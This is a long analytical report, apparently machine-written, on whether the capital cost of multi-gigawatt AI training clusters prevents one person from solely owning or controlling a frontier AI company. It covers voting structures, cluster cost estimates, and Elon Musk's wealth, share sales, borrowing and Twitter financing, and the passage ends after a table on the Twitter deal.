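# Whether the cost of frontier AI prevents one person from owning it alone

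## What does sole ownership of a frontier AI company mean, and how might money limit it?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Training such a model requires a training cluster, which is a very large group of linked AI chips with its buildings and power supply. The largest clusters cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of that is capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets rather than running costs. Because of this cost, some people expect that nobody, however rich, can own a leading AI company alone, and that whoever runs one will have to answer to the people who supply the money and the chips.

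Their argument has four steps, and each could fail.

1. Frontier AI costs more than any one person has. This is false if the largest fortunes have kept pace with the clusters, or if a company can spread the cost over enough years for one fortune to cover it.
2. The owner must therefore turn to other people. This doesn't follow if the company earns enough from its products to pay for its next cluster, though it then has customers to keep happy.
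3. Those other people gain power over the owner. They may not, if they hand over their money without getting any right to object, or if the owner can easily replace the ones who do object.
4. So nobody can control frontier AI alone. Even funders with real power may have it only over how much the owner spends, which leaves the owner free to decide what the AI is for.

Over the course of the list, the argument shifts from what one person can own to what one person can control, and the two can differ greatly.

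### Owning a company and controlling it

In this report, sole ownership means that one person holds all or nearly all of a company's shares. Sole control means that one person can decide what the company does, however much of it they own.

A company that needs outside money can raise equity or debt. Equity is money that investors give in exchange for shares. They have no right to get it back, but they get a claim on future profits and usually a vote. Debt is money that the company must repay with interest. A lender gets no vote, but can write covenants into the loan contract, which are promises that restrict the company and give the lender rights if the company breaks them. The lender can also ask for collateral, which is property it may take if the company fails to repay.

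The founder of Harbour AI, a hypothetical company, owns all 40 of its shares, worth $1 million each. Harbour then sells 60 new shares to investors at the same price, which reduces the founder's stake from 100% to 40%. Investors call this dilution. The founder's shares are still worth $40 million, because the company is now worth $100 million, including the $60 million in cash it raised. But if every share carries one vote, the investors together can now outvote the founder and choose the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive.

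Now suppose the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the new ones carry one. The founder then has 400 votes and the investors have 60. The table shows what happens as Harbour sells more one-vote shares.

| Shares held by others | Founder's part of all shares | Founder's votes, one vote per share | Founder's votes, ten per founder share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 40% | 40% | 87% |
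| 160 | 20% | 20% | 71% |
| 400 | 9% | 9% | 50% |

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who holds a fraction *s* of all the shares has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This is a majority as long as *s* is above one eleventh. Harbour could therefore sell nine-tenths of its shares to others, and its founder would still have enough votes to choose the board.

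If Harbour had borrowed the $60 million instead, the founder would still own every share and cast every vote. But the loan might forbid Harbour to borrow more, and the bank could take the chips if Harbour missed its payments. A sole owner with a large loan may therefore have less freedom to run the company than a founder who has sold most of the shares.

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the gap between owning and controlling a company famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, a recent economics paper, credits them with the first empirical evidence of it. Means had published much of that evidence a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), where he treated ownership as having interests in an enterprise and control as having powers over it. For example, a child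 who inherits a business owns it, while the guardian who runs it for the child controls it. He thought that, for practical purposes, control usually lies with whoever can choose a majority of the board.

One of Means's examples resembles Harbour. In 1925 the carmaker Dodge Brothers issued common stock, four-fifths of which carried no vote for directors. The bank Dillon Read controlled the $130 million company by putting less than $2.25 million into voting shares. Means contrasted legal arrangements like this with control that rests on influence alone. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had long dominated Standard Oil of Indiana with 14.5% of its voting stock, but when its chairman refused to resign, Rockefeller had to campaign for other shareholders' support to remove him, which Harbour's founder would never need to do.

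Means also classified the 200 largest American companies at the end of 1929, excluding banks and similar firms, by how they were controlled. An individual or small group owned half or more of the stock in only 11% of them, which held 6% of the group's wealth. Another 21% were controlled through a legal device such as special voting shares. The largest category, with 44% of the companies and 58% of the wealth, had shareholders so scattered that the managers in effect chose their own successors. These figures are rough, because Means had reasonably firm information on only about two-thirds of the companies. Still, they are a problem for the four-step argument, because big companies had outgrown individual fortunes a century ago and their shareholders as a body did not end up in charge. Means concluded that the corporation had let businesses grow far beyond any one person's wealth while keeping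 them under a single control.

Votes are the clearest source of that control, but not the only one. J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's corporate court, argued in *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that American courts have also considered managerial roles, long-standing ties, contract rights and financial dependence for more than a century. Another Delaware judge used this approach in 2024 to find that Elon Musk controlled the carmaker Tesla without holding a majority of its stock. Laster was defending the approach against critics whose work had helped bring about a 2025 Delaware statute that defines control more narrowly. Because of that statute, a person may now control a company in practice without meeting the legal definition.

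Funders can also gain control of a company that depends on their money. Means mentioned banks that dictate policy to companies deeply in their debt, and thought that suppliers and customers could also have considerable control. This gives the third step of the argument some support, but how much depends on exactly what a funder can stop.

### Checks on spending and checks on use

A check is an outside party's power to stop or change an owner's decision. A check on spending limits how much the owner can spend or borrow, or at what price. A check on use limits how the owner trains, releases or uses the AI.

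If Harbour's bank forbids it to owe more than $150 million, the bank has a check on spending. Harbour may have to build a smaller cluster, but the bank has no say in whether the resulting model writes advertisements or runs surveillance. A large customer has a check on use if it can cancel its contract when Harbour releases a model without outside testing. That check may be weak, since Harbour can decide that the release is worth more than the contract.

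Checks on spending and checks on use can overlap. A lender who refuses to pay for a cluster may prevent a dangerous model from existing, whatever the lender's reasons. Any funder could also, in principle, restrict how the AI is used by offering money only on conditions about safety or purpose. But a funder who wants to be repaid has no obvious reason to do this unless the use of the AI threatens repayment. People who hope that money will restrain the owner of a frontier AI company usually have checks on use in mind, but ordinary finance most readily provides checks on spending.

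### When a supplier has power

Control over supplies is a third source of power over a company, besides voting rights and loan contracts. A chip maker that owns no shares in Harbour and has lent it nothing could still halt it by selling its chips to someone else. The standard account of this power is resource dependence theory, from Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Its central claim is that organisations tend to yield to whoever controls the resources they need. According to TheorizeIt's reference entry *Resource dependency theory*, that power depends on the importance of the resource, discretion over it, and the alternatives to it.

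The resource must matter to the organisation. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that Pfeffer and Salancik judged this by whether the organisation could keep operating without it, and that price is a poor guide. A cheap electrical part can matter more than an expensive building if the cluster cannot run without the part.

The supplier must also have discretion, the freedom to withhold the resource or set terms for it. Harbour's shareholders had discretion over their $60 million only until they paid it in. They can still sell their shares to somebody else, but they cannot take the money out of the company, and they regain leverage only when Harbour wants to sell more shares. A bank regains leverage whenever a loan falls due.

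Alternatives must also be few. If six banks want to lend to Harbour on similar terms, none of them can dictate to it, however badly Harbour needs the loan. Pfeffer and Salancik built here on the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that one party's dependence on another increases the more it wants what the other can provide, and decreases as the same thing becomes available elsewhere.

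These conditions can be used to test any funder, from a shareholder to a foreign state. A funder who fails one of them has little hold over the owner, even after paying in billions. But dependence can run both ways, as Davis and Cobb (2009) point out in *Resource Dependence Theory*. General Motors needed car bodies that only Fisher Body could make in volume, and Fisher had hardly any other buyer. A supplier that sells a large part of its output to one AI company may be in Fisher's position. Owners also try to reduce their dependence, and Davis and Cobb rank the methods by how much each restricts the owner, from keeping several suppliers, through joint ventures and offering the supplier a board seat, to merging with the other organisation.

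Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders exert power over an organisation mainly through the choice of who runs it. A founder with most of the votes is therefore hard to restrain, because the founder makes that choice. Funders can use only contract terms and the threat to refuse more money.

The evidence for the theory is decent but uneven. Nienhüser judged the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb were more guarded, because Pfeffer and Salancik's work on mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for a single company. Nienhüser also noted that Pfeffer and Salancik did not work out when an organisation gives in to pressure and when it resists. The three conditions can therefore show that a funder is able to press an owner, but only actual cases can show whether the owner yields.

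### Why Elon Musk's companies are the main case

Elon Musk's case is the best documented. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, he launched SpaceX in 2002, and it now flies rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. He also started xAI, a frontier AI company, and his other companies include X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and Tesla, which makes electric cars. xAI took over X in March 2025 and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so anyone who wants a share of xAI must now buy a share of SpaceX. Tesla is still separate, although The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026) reported in November that independent directors of the two companies were negotiating a merger without him. Musk is a hard test for the claim that nobody can afford frontier AI, since the South China Morning Post's *Elon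 Musk becomes world's first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026) put his fortune at almost $1.05 trillion when SpaceX's shares began trading in June. His position is also like that of Harbour's founder, on a much larger scale. He held about 42% of SpaceX's equity, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), and was expected to have about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The case is well documented mainly because of that filing, since SpaceX could not sell shares to the public without publishing its accounts, which include xAI and X, and describing its share classes and its dealings with insiders. Musk's case cannot prove that funders restrain AI owners in general, but it could refute the argument's conclusion that nobody can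 control frontier AI alone, because that would take only one counterexample.

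## What does a multi-gigawatt training cluster cost?

At late-2026 prices, a training cluster costs roughly $40 billion per gigawatt to build. About two-thirds of that pays for chips and the equipment around them, which the owner will probably want to replace within a few years. Published estimates run from $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because estimators mean different things by a gigawatt.

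### The parts of a gigawatt

AI companies buy chips in racks, which are cabinets that also hold memory, wiring and cooling. Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. Each rack in its newest generation, Vera Rubin, holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation, and draws about 220 kilowatts.

According to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, the investment research firm Bernstein priced one of these racks at about $7.5 million in October 2026 and calculated that a site drawing one gigawatt in total could run 3,557 of them. The table multiplies Bernstein's prices for the parts of a rack by 3,557 and adds the firm's figures for everything outside the racks.

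| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| Other rack parts | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling plant | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
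| **Total** | **$39.5 billion** | **100%** |

Bernstein calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29% of all spending on an AI data center, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article. Bernstein's October figures suggest that an owner would save little per gigawatt by designing its own chips, as Google and OpenAI have done. One of Google's systems costs just over a third as much as a Vera Rubin rack, but it draws only about 80 kilowatts, so a gigawatt site needs 9,783 of them and costs $39 billion. OpenAI's design was the cheapest in the comparison, at $34.6 billion. These figures are costs per gigawatt, and two sites that draw the same power can do very different amounts of computing.

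### Why the estimates disagree

A cluster's power in gigawatts can refer to three quantities. Server power is what the AI servers alone draw. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, and facility power also adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size and cost of data centers, puts IT power at 1.14 times server power. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. A cluster with one gigawatt of server power therefore needs a site that can draw about 1.5 gigawatts.

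Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its estimate per gigawatt of facility power is closer to $30 billion, because a site limited to one gigawatt in total can power only about two-thirds as many servers. Epoch now quotes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for computing and $12 billion for construction. Nearly all of the difference between $44 billion and $38 billion comes from the change of unit. A gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 gigawatts of IT power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion.

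In 2025 Bernstein estimated a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributed the difference to Nvidia having future, more expensive chips in mind. Vera Rubin is the first test of that explanation, and its cost of $39.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power is well below Nvidia's range. However, the racks use only 78% of the site's power in Bernstein's model, so the cost per gigawatt drawn by the racks is about $51 billion. Nvidia's figure was about right if it was counting power that way.

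Memory prices have also moved the estimates. In June 2026, Bernstein put a Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million and a gigawatt at $47.3 billion, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein dismissed the commonly quoted price of about $8 million per rack as outdated because it expected memory to become much more expensive. Four months later it cut its estimate to $7.5 million, mainly because it now expected cheaper memory and less storage in each rack. In May, PC Gamer had reported an outside estimate of $7.8 million per rack, including more than $2 million for memory. The chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn also quoted $47 billion per gigawatt in June, according to 董 in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*. He used the same 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so his figure probably repeats Bernstein's. Prices could rise again. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits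 $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, linked rising costs to a new Nvidia pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year.

Bernstein assumes that a site draws 1.15 times its IT power, so its Vera Rubin estimate converts to about $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with Epoch's $38 billion. Epoch uses one price for every generation of chip because it found that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. Bernstein's higher figure may mean that Vera Rubin costs more per watt than earlier chips, or only that Bernstein assumes higher prices for every generation. As a rough check, Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) puts the full cost of an average large American project of 62 megawatts at $2.1–2.4 billion, or $34–39 billion per gigawatt. From here on, a gigawatt means a gigawatt of IT power unless otherwise noted.

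### From purchase price to yearly cost

A cluster's owner has to recover the purchase price before the equipment stops being useful. The owner also needs a return on the money, which a lender charges interest for or which could have earned something elsewhere. The capital recovery factor (CRF) combines these two costs. It gives the fraction of the purchase price that the equipment costs in each year of its life:

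CRF = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here *r* is the yearly cost of money and *n* is the equipment's life in years. Suppose a machine costs $1 million and lasts five years, and money costs 8% a year. The factor is then 0.25, so the machine costs $250,000 a year. On average, $200,000 of this repays the purchase price and $50,000 covers the cost of the money. The machine would cost $388,000 a year if it lasted three years and $192,000 if it lasted seven.

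In a separate model, Epoch AI applied this method to a typical one-gigawatt data center owned by a large American cloud company. It used a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. After adding electricity, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water, it estimated a total cost of about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

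This model's result fits the newer figure of $38 billion, but it is not the yearly equivalent of the $44 billion estimate, because the model uses its own prices for hardware and construction and counts IT power. Multiplying $26 billion by 0.24 and $12 billion by 0.13 gives $7.8 billion a year, and the model's electricity assumptions add about $0.6 billion. The same calculation for the $44 billion estimate would give $9 billion before electricity, because that estimate describes a larger site.

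Bernstein made a simpler calculation for Vera Rubin. It divided the whole $39.5 billion by six years, which gives $6.6 billion a year, and put electricity at $1.3 billion a year. Its electricity bill is about twice Epoch's because Bernstein assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Epoch assumed 8.3 cents and average use of only 71% of the site's capacity. Even on Bernstein's assumptions, electricity is only about a sixth of the total, so cheap power does little to make a cluster affordable.

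Nobody yet knows for sure how long the chips last, so companies have to choose a lifetime for their accounts. 东方财富网 lists six years for Google's servers, five for Amazon's, four to five for Meta's, and two to six for Microsoft's computing equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumed three years, on the grounds that GPUs in data centers often last no longer than that.

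A working chip can also become too outdated to be worth using at the frontier. According to Bernstein's June figures, Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips provide about twice as much computing per gigawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell, and about 1.8 times as much per dollar. An owner who keeps Blackwell chips for seven years will have a cheap cluster, but a rival with newer chips could train a much larger model on the same power. The old chips may still earn money from less demanding work, especially while computing is scarce. Bernstein expects operators to keep old GPUs running as long as they can and put new ones in new buildings, unless a power shortage forces them to choose between the two.

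### Clusters of one, three and five gigawatts

The table applies these estimates to clusters of three sizes. The first two rows use Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, and the third uses Bernstein's Vera Rubin estimate, converted to IT power. The yearly costs come from a separate Epoch model.

| | 1 GW | 3 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $38 billion | $114 billion | $190 billion |
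| Part of it for computing equipment | $26 billion | $78 billion | $130 billion |
| Purchase price with Vera Rubin | $45 billion | $136 billion | $227 billion |
| Yearly cost | $8.5 billion | $25.5 billion | $42.5 billion |
| Yearly cost if chips last seven years | $7 billion | $21 billion | $35 billion |
| Yearly cost if chips last three years | $13 billion | $39 billion | $65 billion |

The yearly cost already includes the purchase price, spread over the life of the equipment, so adding the two would count the purchase price twice. The purchase price is the cash the owner must find at the start, while the yearly cost is the amount that revenue from the cluster, or the owner, must cover each year to keep it running.

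Replacing the chips costs about two-thirds of the cluster's original price, because the buildings and power equipment can stay. The owner of a five-gigawatt cluster who replaces its computing equipment once, after five years, would spend $320 billion on capital over ten years. This assumes the new equipment costs the same per gigawatt as the old and that the existing cooling can handle it.

The figures for three and five gigawatts are the cost of one gigawatt multiplied by three and five. A very large buyer may get a discount, or may push up prices by trying to buy so much at once. Epoch's yearly model assumes that all the power comes from the public grid. An owner who can't wait for a grid connection has to pay for generators as well.

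### Real sites in late 2026

No single site had reached three gigawatts by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

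Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cost of xAI's site at $35.8 billion and shows how quickly an owner can need the money. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. By October the site had about 110,000 Nvidia chips and was worth $9.1 billion. A second group of chips brought it to $18.6 billion in April 2026, and by June it had reached its present $35.8 billion. xAI therefore added almost $27 billion of equipment and buildings in eight months, or more than $3 billion a month. Epoch expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts and $58 billion in early 2027. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts xAI's older Memphis site at 340 megawatts and $12.9 billion, so the two sites together now cost about $49 billion.

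Epoch lists planned sizes for the largest sites, which give a rough idea of costs over the next few years. The last column shows each size multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | $86 billion |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | $73 billion |
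| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | $67 billion |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | $62 billion |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | $58 billion |

These costs are estimates, not figures from company accounts. Epoch usually estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then multiplies by a standard price per unit of power. It reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimate for Colossus 2 should be more accurate than most, because SpaceX published the number of chips and their power when it prepared to sell shares, but it is an estimate of what the site is worth, not of what SpaceX has spent. Fairwater's cost is less certain. In 2025 Epoch expected the site to cost more than $100 billion and be complete by September 2027, but the November 2026 figures imply a lower cost and a later completion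 date.

A five-gigawatt cluster built in the next few years would have to combine several sites or be more than twice the size of the largest site that Epoch tracks.

### One training run and everything else

Training one model costs much less than the cluster that trains it. Suppose Harbour AI, the hypothetical company from the previous section, has grown large enough to own a one-gigawatt cluster and uses all of it for three months to train a model. At $8.5 billion a year, the run costs about $2.1 billion, but Harbour needed $38 billion for the cluster before it could start training.

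Harbour also needs the cluster to test ideas on smaller models, and some of its larger runs will fail. If that work takes six months of the year and serving users takes three, the final training run takes the other three and accounts for only a quarter of the yearly bill. Competing at the frontier therefore costs far more than one successful run. Unlike the other two uses, serving users brings in revenue, but if Harbour's product becomes popular, the company must either take computing away from research or buy more.

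Staff cost less than the cluster. If Harbour employed 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year each, they would cost $1 billion, about an eighth as much as the cluster. Running the site takes few people. Axios reports that an average data center in Virginia has about 50 employees, although construction can need 1,500 workers at its peak.

It is often unclear what large figures for the cost of a model include. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* mentions a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that building one AI model may someday cost $100 billion. At Epoch's yearly cost, that would pay for a five-gigawatt cluster for more than two years, far longer than the three months in Harbour's example. The figure is a much closer match for the price of the cluster itself, since $100 billion would buy about 2.6 gigawatts.

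In November 2025, Epoch projected that if past growth continued, the largest training run in two years' time could use computing equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing, a cluster for that run would cost about $80 billion. With Vera Rubin chips, it might cost about $45 billion if they improve on Blackwell by as much as Bernstein calculated in June. Better chips can therefore make a given model much cheaper to train, although frontier companies have so far tended to spend such savings on larger models.

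### Renting instead of buying

A company that rents its cluster doesn't have to pay the purchase price. The cluster's owner buys the chips, and the company pays a monthly bill from revenue or from money it has raised. When the contract ends, the company can move to newer chips without selling the old ones.

Renting chips was very expensive in late 2026. Bavto (2026) reported that Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 through June 2029, or $11 billion a year and about $30 billion in total. The second group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 raised that site's estimated cost by $9.5 billion. If Google is renting similar equipment, its payments would cover the purchase price in about ten months. This fits what SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said about the company recovering its investment in less than a year, though Bavto noted that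 he did not say whether the investment included power, cooling and land.

Those chips at Colossus 2 draw about a quarter of a gigawatt. On the same assumption, Google is paying about $44 billion a year per gigawatt, five times Epoch's estimate of the yearly cost of owning one. Renting three gigawatts at that rate would cost $132 billion a year, more than the $114 billion price of buying them. One contract signed during a shortage is weak evidence of future rents, and a company that signs for longer or rents more capacity may pay much less. Still, renting a multi-gigawatt cluster for several years at such prices would cost much more in total than buying one, although the first payment would be smaller.

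High rents help an owner who has spare computing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, which includes H100 chips two generations behind Vera Rubin, and it also uses some of Colossus 2. SpaceX owns both sites, and the rental income makes their net cost lower than their purchase price suggests.

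## Could the richest person alive pay for one alone?

On paper, the richest person alive could pay for a cluster alone. One with five gigawatts of server power would cost about $220 billion at Epoch's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Forbes put Elon Musk's fortune at $890 billion on 1 December 2026, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), so the cluster would take about a quarter of it. But nearly all of that fortune is in shares, and he would have to give up far more than a quarter of it to raise $220 billion in cash.

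### The largest fortunes compared with a cluster

The table repeats the comparison for the six richest people on the Forbes list.

| Person | Main source of wealth | Fortune | Five-gigawatt cluster as a share of it | Gigawatts the fortune would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | $890 billion | 25% | 20.2 |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | $377 billion | 58% | 8.6 |
| Larry Page | Google | $244 billion | 90% | 5.5 |
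| Sergey Brin | Google | $225 billion | 98% | 5.1 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $218 billion | 101% | 5.0 |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies | $194 billion | 113% | 4.4 |

Four people could therefore buy the cluster on paper, though Page and Brin would have little left. Zuckerberg is $2 billion short. All ten of the richest people could buy a one-gigawatt cluster, since the tenth, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, has $150 billion. Keeping a cluster at the frontier is harder, because five gigawatts of server power would cost about $370 billion with one replacement of the computing equipment. Only Musk and Bezos have that much, and Bezos would have almost nothing left to pay for electricity or staff.

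These comparisons can change within weeks. Gulf News' *Elon Musk's $1 trillion fortune* (2026) reports that Forbes put Ellison's fortune at $232 billion when SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. He could have bought the cluster then. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost $44 billion, the price of a gigawatt, as the company's shares fell 25%.

Musk's fortune has moved the most. According to Burleigh's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026), Bloomberg's index of billionaires put it at $1.32 trillion on 16 June, $957 billion eight days later and $683.6 billion at the start of August. It passed $1 trillion again in early October, and by 3 December it was a little over $900 billion, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). The fall from 16 June to the start of August would have paid for almost three five-gigawatt clusters. Even at the low point, one such cluster would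 have cost less than a third of his fortune.

Buying a cluster is much cheaper than buying an existing leading AI company. SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion at its initial public offering price. Musk held about 42% of the equity before the offering, so buying out everyone else at that price would cost him more than $1 trillion. He doesn't have that much, and most of his wealth is in SpaceX shares, which he would need to keep. If the shares rise, his fortune grows, but so does the cost of buying the rest. Sole ownership is therefore realistic only for a company that its owner funds from the beginning.

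### How much of the money is available

Musk's fortune stood at $1.04 trillion in October. About $157 billion of it was in Tesla, $13 billion in The Boring Company and $3 billion in Neuralink. Nearly all of the remaining $867 billion or so, 83% of the total, was in SpaceX. Burleigh counts about 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, apparently including 1.3 billion unvested restricted shares. Holders cannot freely sell unvested shares until they meet conditions such as staying at the company for a set time or reaching a target. If Burleigh's total does include the unvested shares, more than a quarter of Musk's SpaceX shares are still subject to such conditions.

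He can't sell the other SpaceX shares yet either. Companies that go public usually agree with their banks on a lock-up, a period in which existing shareholders may not sell. Musk's lasts 366 days, according to Fortune (2026), so it ends around mid-June 2027. Other holders could sell sooner. Towfighi (2026), in *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today*, reported one such release on 6 August. Banks can often agree to end a lock-up early, but they have reason to refuse if a large sale would hurt the investors who just bought shares from them.

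Until then, Tesla is the only large holding Musk can sell, and he could lose that option too, because the proposed merger could turn his Tesla shares into SpaceX shares. Noveliana (2026), in *10 Orang Terkaya di Dunia Desember 2026, Jensen Huang Terdepak*, expected the merger to be complete by the end of December. That now looks very unlikely. *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the companies had not agreed on terms by 3 December. Holders of more than half of Tesla's shares would also have to approve the terms.

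The IPO gave Musk no cash, because SpaceX was the seller. The company sold 555.6 million new shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The banks had an option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, which would bring the total to the $86 billion that Fortune reported.

### Raising $100 billion by selling shares

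Suppose that Musk's lock-up has ended and he wants $100 billion in cash, enough for a cluster of a little over two gigawatts. The amount of stock he has to sell depends on tax and on how far the price falls while he sells:

V = C / ((1 − d)(1 − t))

Here *V* is the value of the shares at the pre-sale price, *C* is the cash he wants to keep, *d* is the average discount he must accept and *t* is the tax rate. Assume he pays the top American federal rate on long-term gains, 23.8% including a surcharge on investment income, and owes no state tax because he lives in Texas. Also assume he got the shares for almost nothing, so nearly the whole sale price counts as a gain, and that he sells at an average of 10% below the pre-sale price.

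He would then have to sell shares worth $146 billion. Buyers would pay him $131 billion for them, a discount of about 10%, and he would owe $31 billion in tax, leaving him about $100 billion. At a 30% discount, he would have to sell $187 billion of shares to keep the same amount.

A 10% discount may be optimistic. At the IPO price, $146 billion of stock is about 1.1 billion shares, roughly 1.7 times as many as SpaceX sold in the largest IPO ever. Investors also tend to see a founder's sale as a bad sign, because the founder may know something about the company that they do not. If the price of all his shares fell by 10% and stayed there, he would lose another $74 billion on the shares he kept. Raising $100 billion would then reduce his fortune by $120 billion, from $890 billion to $770 billion, including the new cash.

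Selling slowly might reduce the discount, and American securities law may require it. Rule 144 limits what a company's insiders can sell in the open market in any three months to the greater of 1% of the shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume. One percent of SpaceX is worth at most about $18 billion at the IPO price. At that pace he would need two years to sell $146 billion of shares. Heavy trading would raise the limit. He could also avoid it through a registered public offering, but he would then need banks to find buyers for an enormous block of shares.

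An owner doesn't need all the money on the first day, since a cluster grows in stages. If Musk built a five-gigawatt cluster over four years, he would need $55 billion in cash a year. To raise that on the same assumptions, he would have to sell $80 billion of shares a year, almost the size of the SpaceX IPO. In total he would sell $321 billion of shares, or 36% of his present fortune instead of the 25% in the table. Bezos would have to sell 85% of his, if he also paid 23.8% tax on nearly the whole sale price. Page and Brin, who can afford the cluster on paper, could not raise the money even by selling everything.

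For the head of an existing AI company, paying out of a personal fortune is also wasteful, because selling shares to raise the money can leave them with a smaller stake than letting investors pay. Suppose Musk owns 42% of a SpaceX worth $1.8 trillion, and the company needs $100 billion. If SpaceX sells new shares to investors, it owes no tax on the money and Musk's stake falls to about 40%. If he instead sells $146 billion of his own shares on the terms above and uses the $100 billion left over to buy the new shares, his stake falls to about 37% and he pays $31 billion in tax.

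### Borrowing against shares

A rich shareholder can also borrow against the shares. This avoids the tax on gains, and the borrower usually keeps the votes. But banks lend only a small part of what the shares are worth, because the price may fall before they can sell the shares. When Musk first arranged to buy Twitter in April 2022, his plan included a personal loan of $12.5 billion, 20% of the value of the roughly $62.5 billion of Tesla shares that secured it. On those terms, a $100 billion loan would need $500 billion of collateral, more than half of his wealth in December 2026.

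Suppose he had taken out that loan on 16 June 2026, when his fortune was at its highest, and that the banks could demand more collateral once the debt reached 35% of the shares' value, which would happen if the shares fell by 43%. His fortune fell by 48% in the next seven weeks, and his SpaceX shares probably fell even further. If the collateral also fell by 48%, it would be worth $260 billion, and he would have to pledge another $240 billion of shares to bring the loan back to 20% of the collateral's value. If he couldn't, the banks could sell the shares they held, which would probably push the price down further.

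Interest is a smaller but still serious problem. At 6%, a $100 billion loan costs $6 billion a year, and shares that pay no dividend provide no cash to cover it. Companies may also limit their executives' borrowing. In 2023 Tesla disclosed that its chief executive could borrow against his Tesla shares only up to $3.5 billion or 25% of the pledged shares' value, whichever was less. Borrowing can therefore help an owner who needs a few billion dollars quickly, but it is unlikely to pay for a multi-gigawatt cluster.

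### What happened when Musk bought Twitter

Musk's purchase of Twitter is the best available test, because he had to raise a very large sum quickly for something he wanted to control. In April 2022 he agreed to pay about $44 billion, less than a fifth of his fortune of roughly $250 billion. A five-gigawatt cluster would take a larger share of his fortune today. The table reconstructs where the money for Twitter came from, based mostly on his disclosures to American securities regulators.

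| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Bank loans to Twitter itself | $13 billion |
| Money promised by co-investors | $7 billion |
| Twitter shares that other holders kept instead of selling | $3 billion |
| Twitter shares that Musk already owned | $4 billion |
| The rest, mainly from Musk's sales of Tesla shares | $17 billion |

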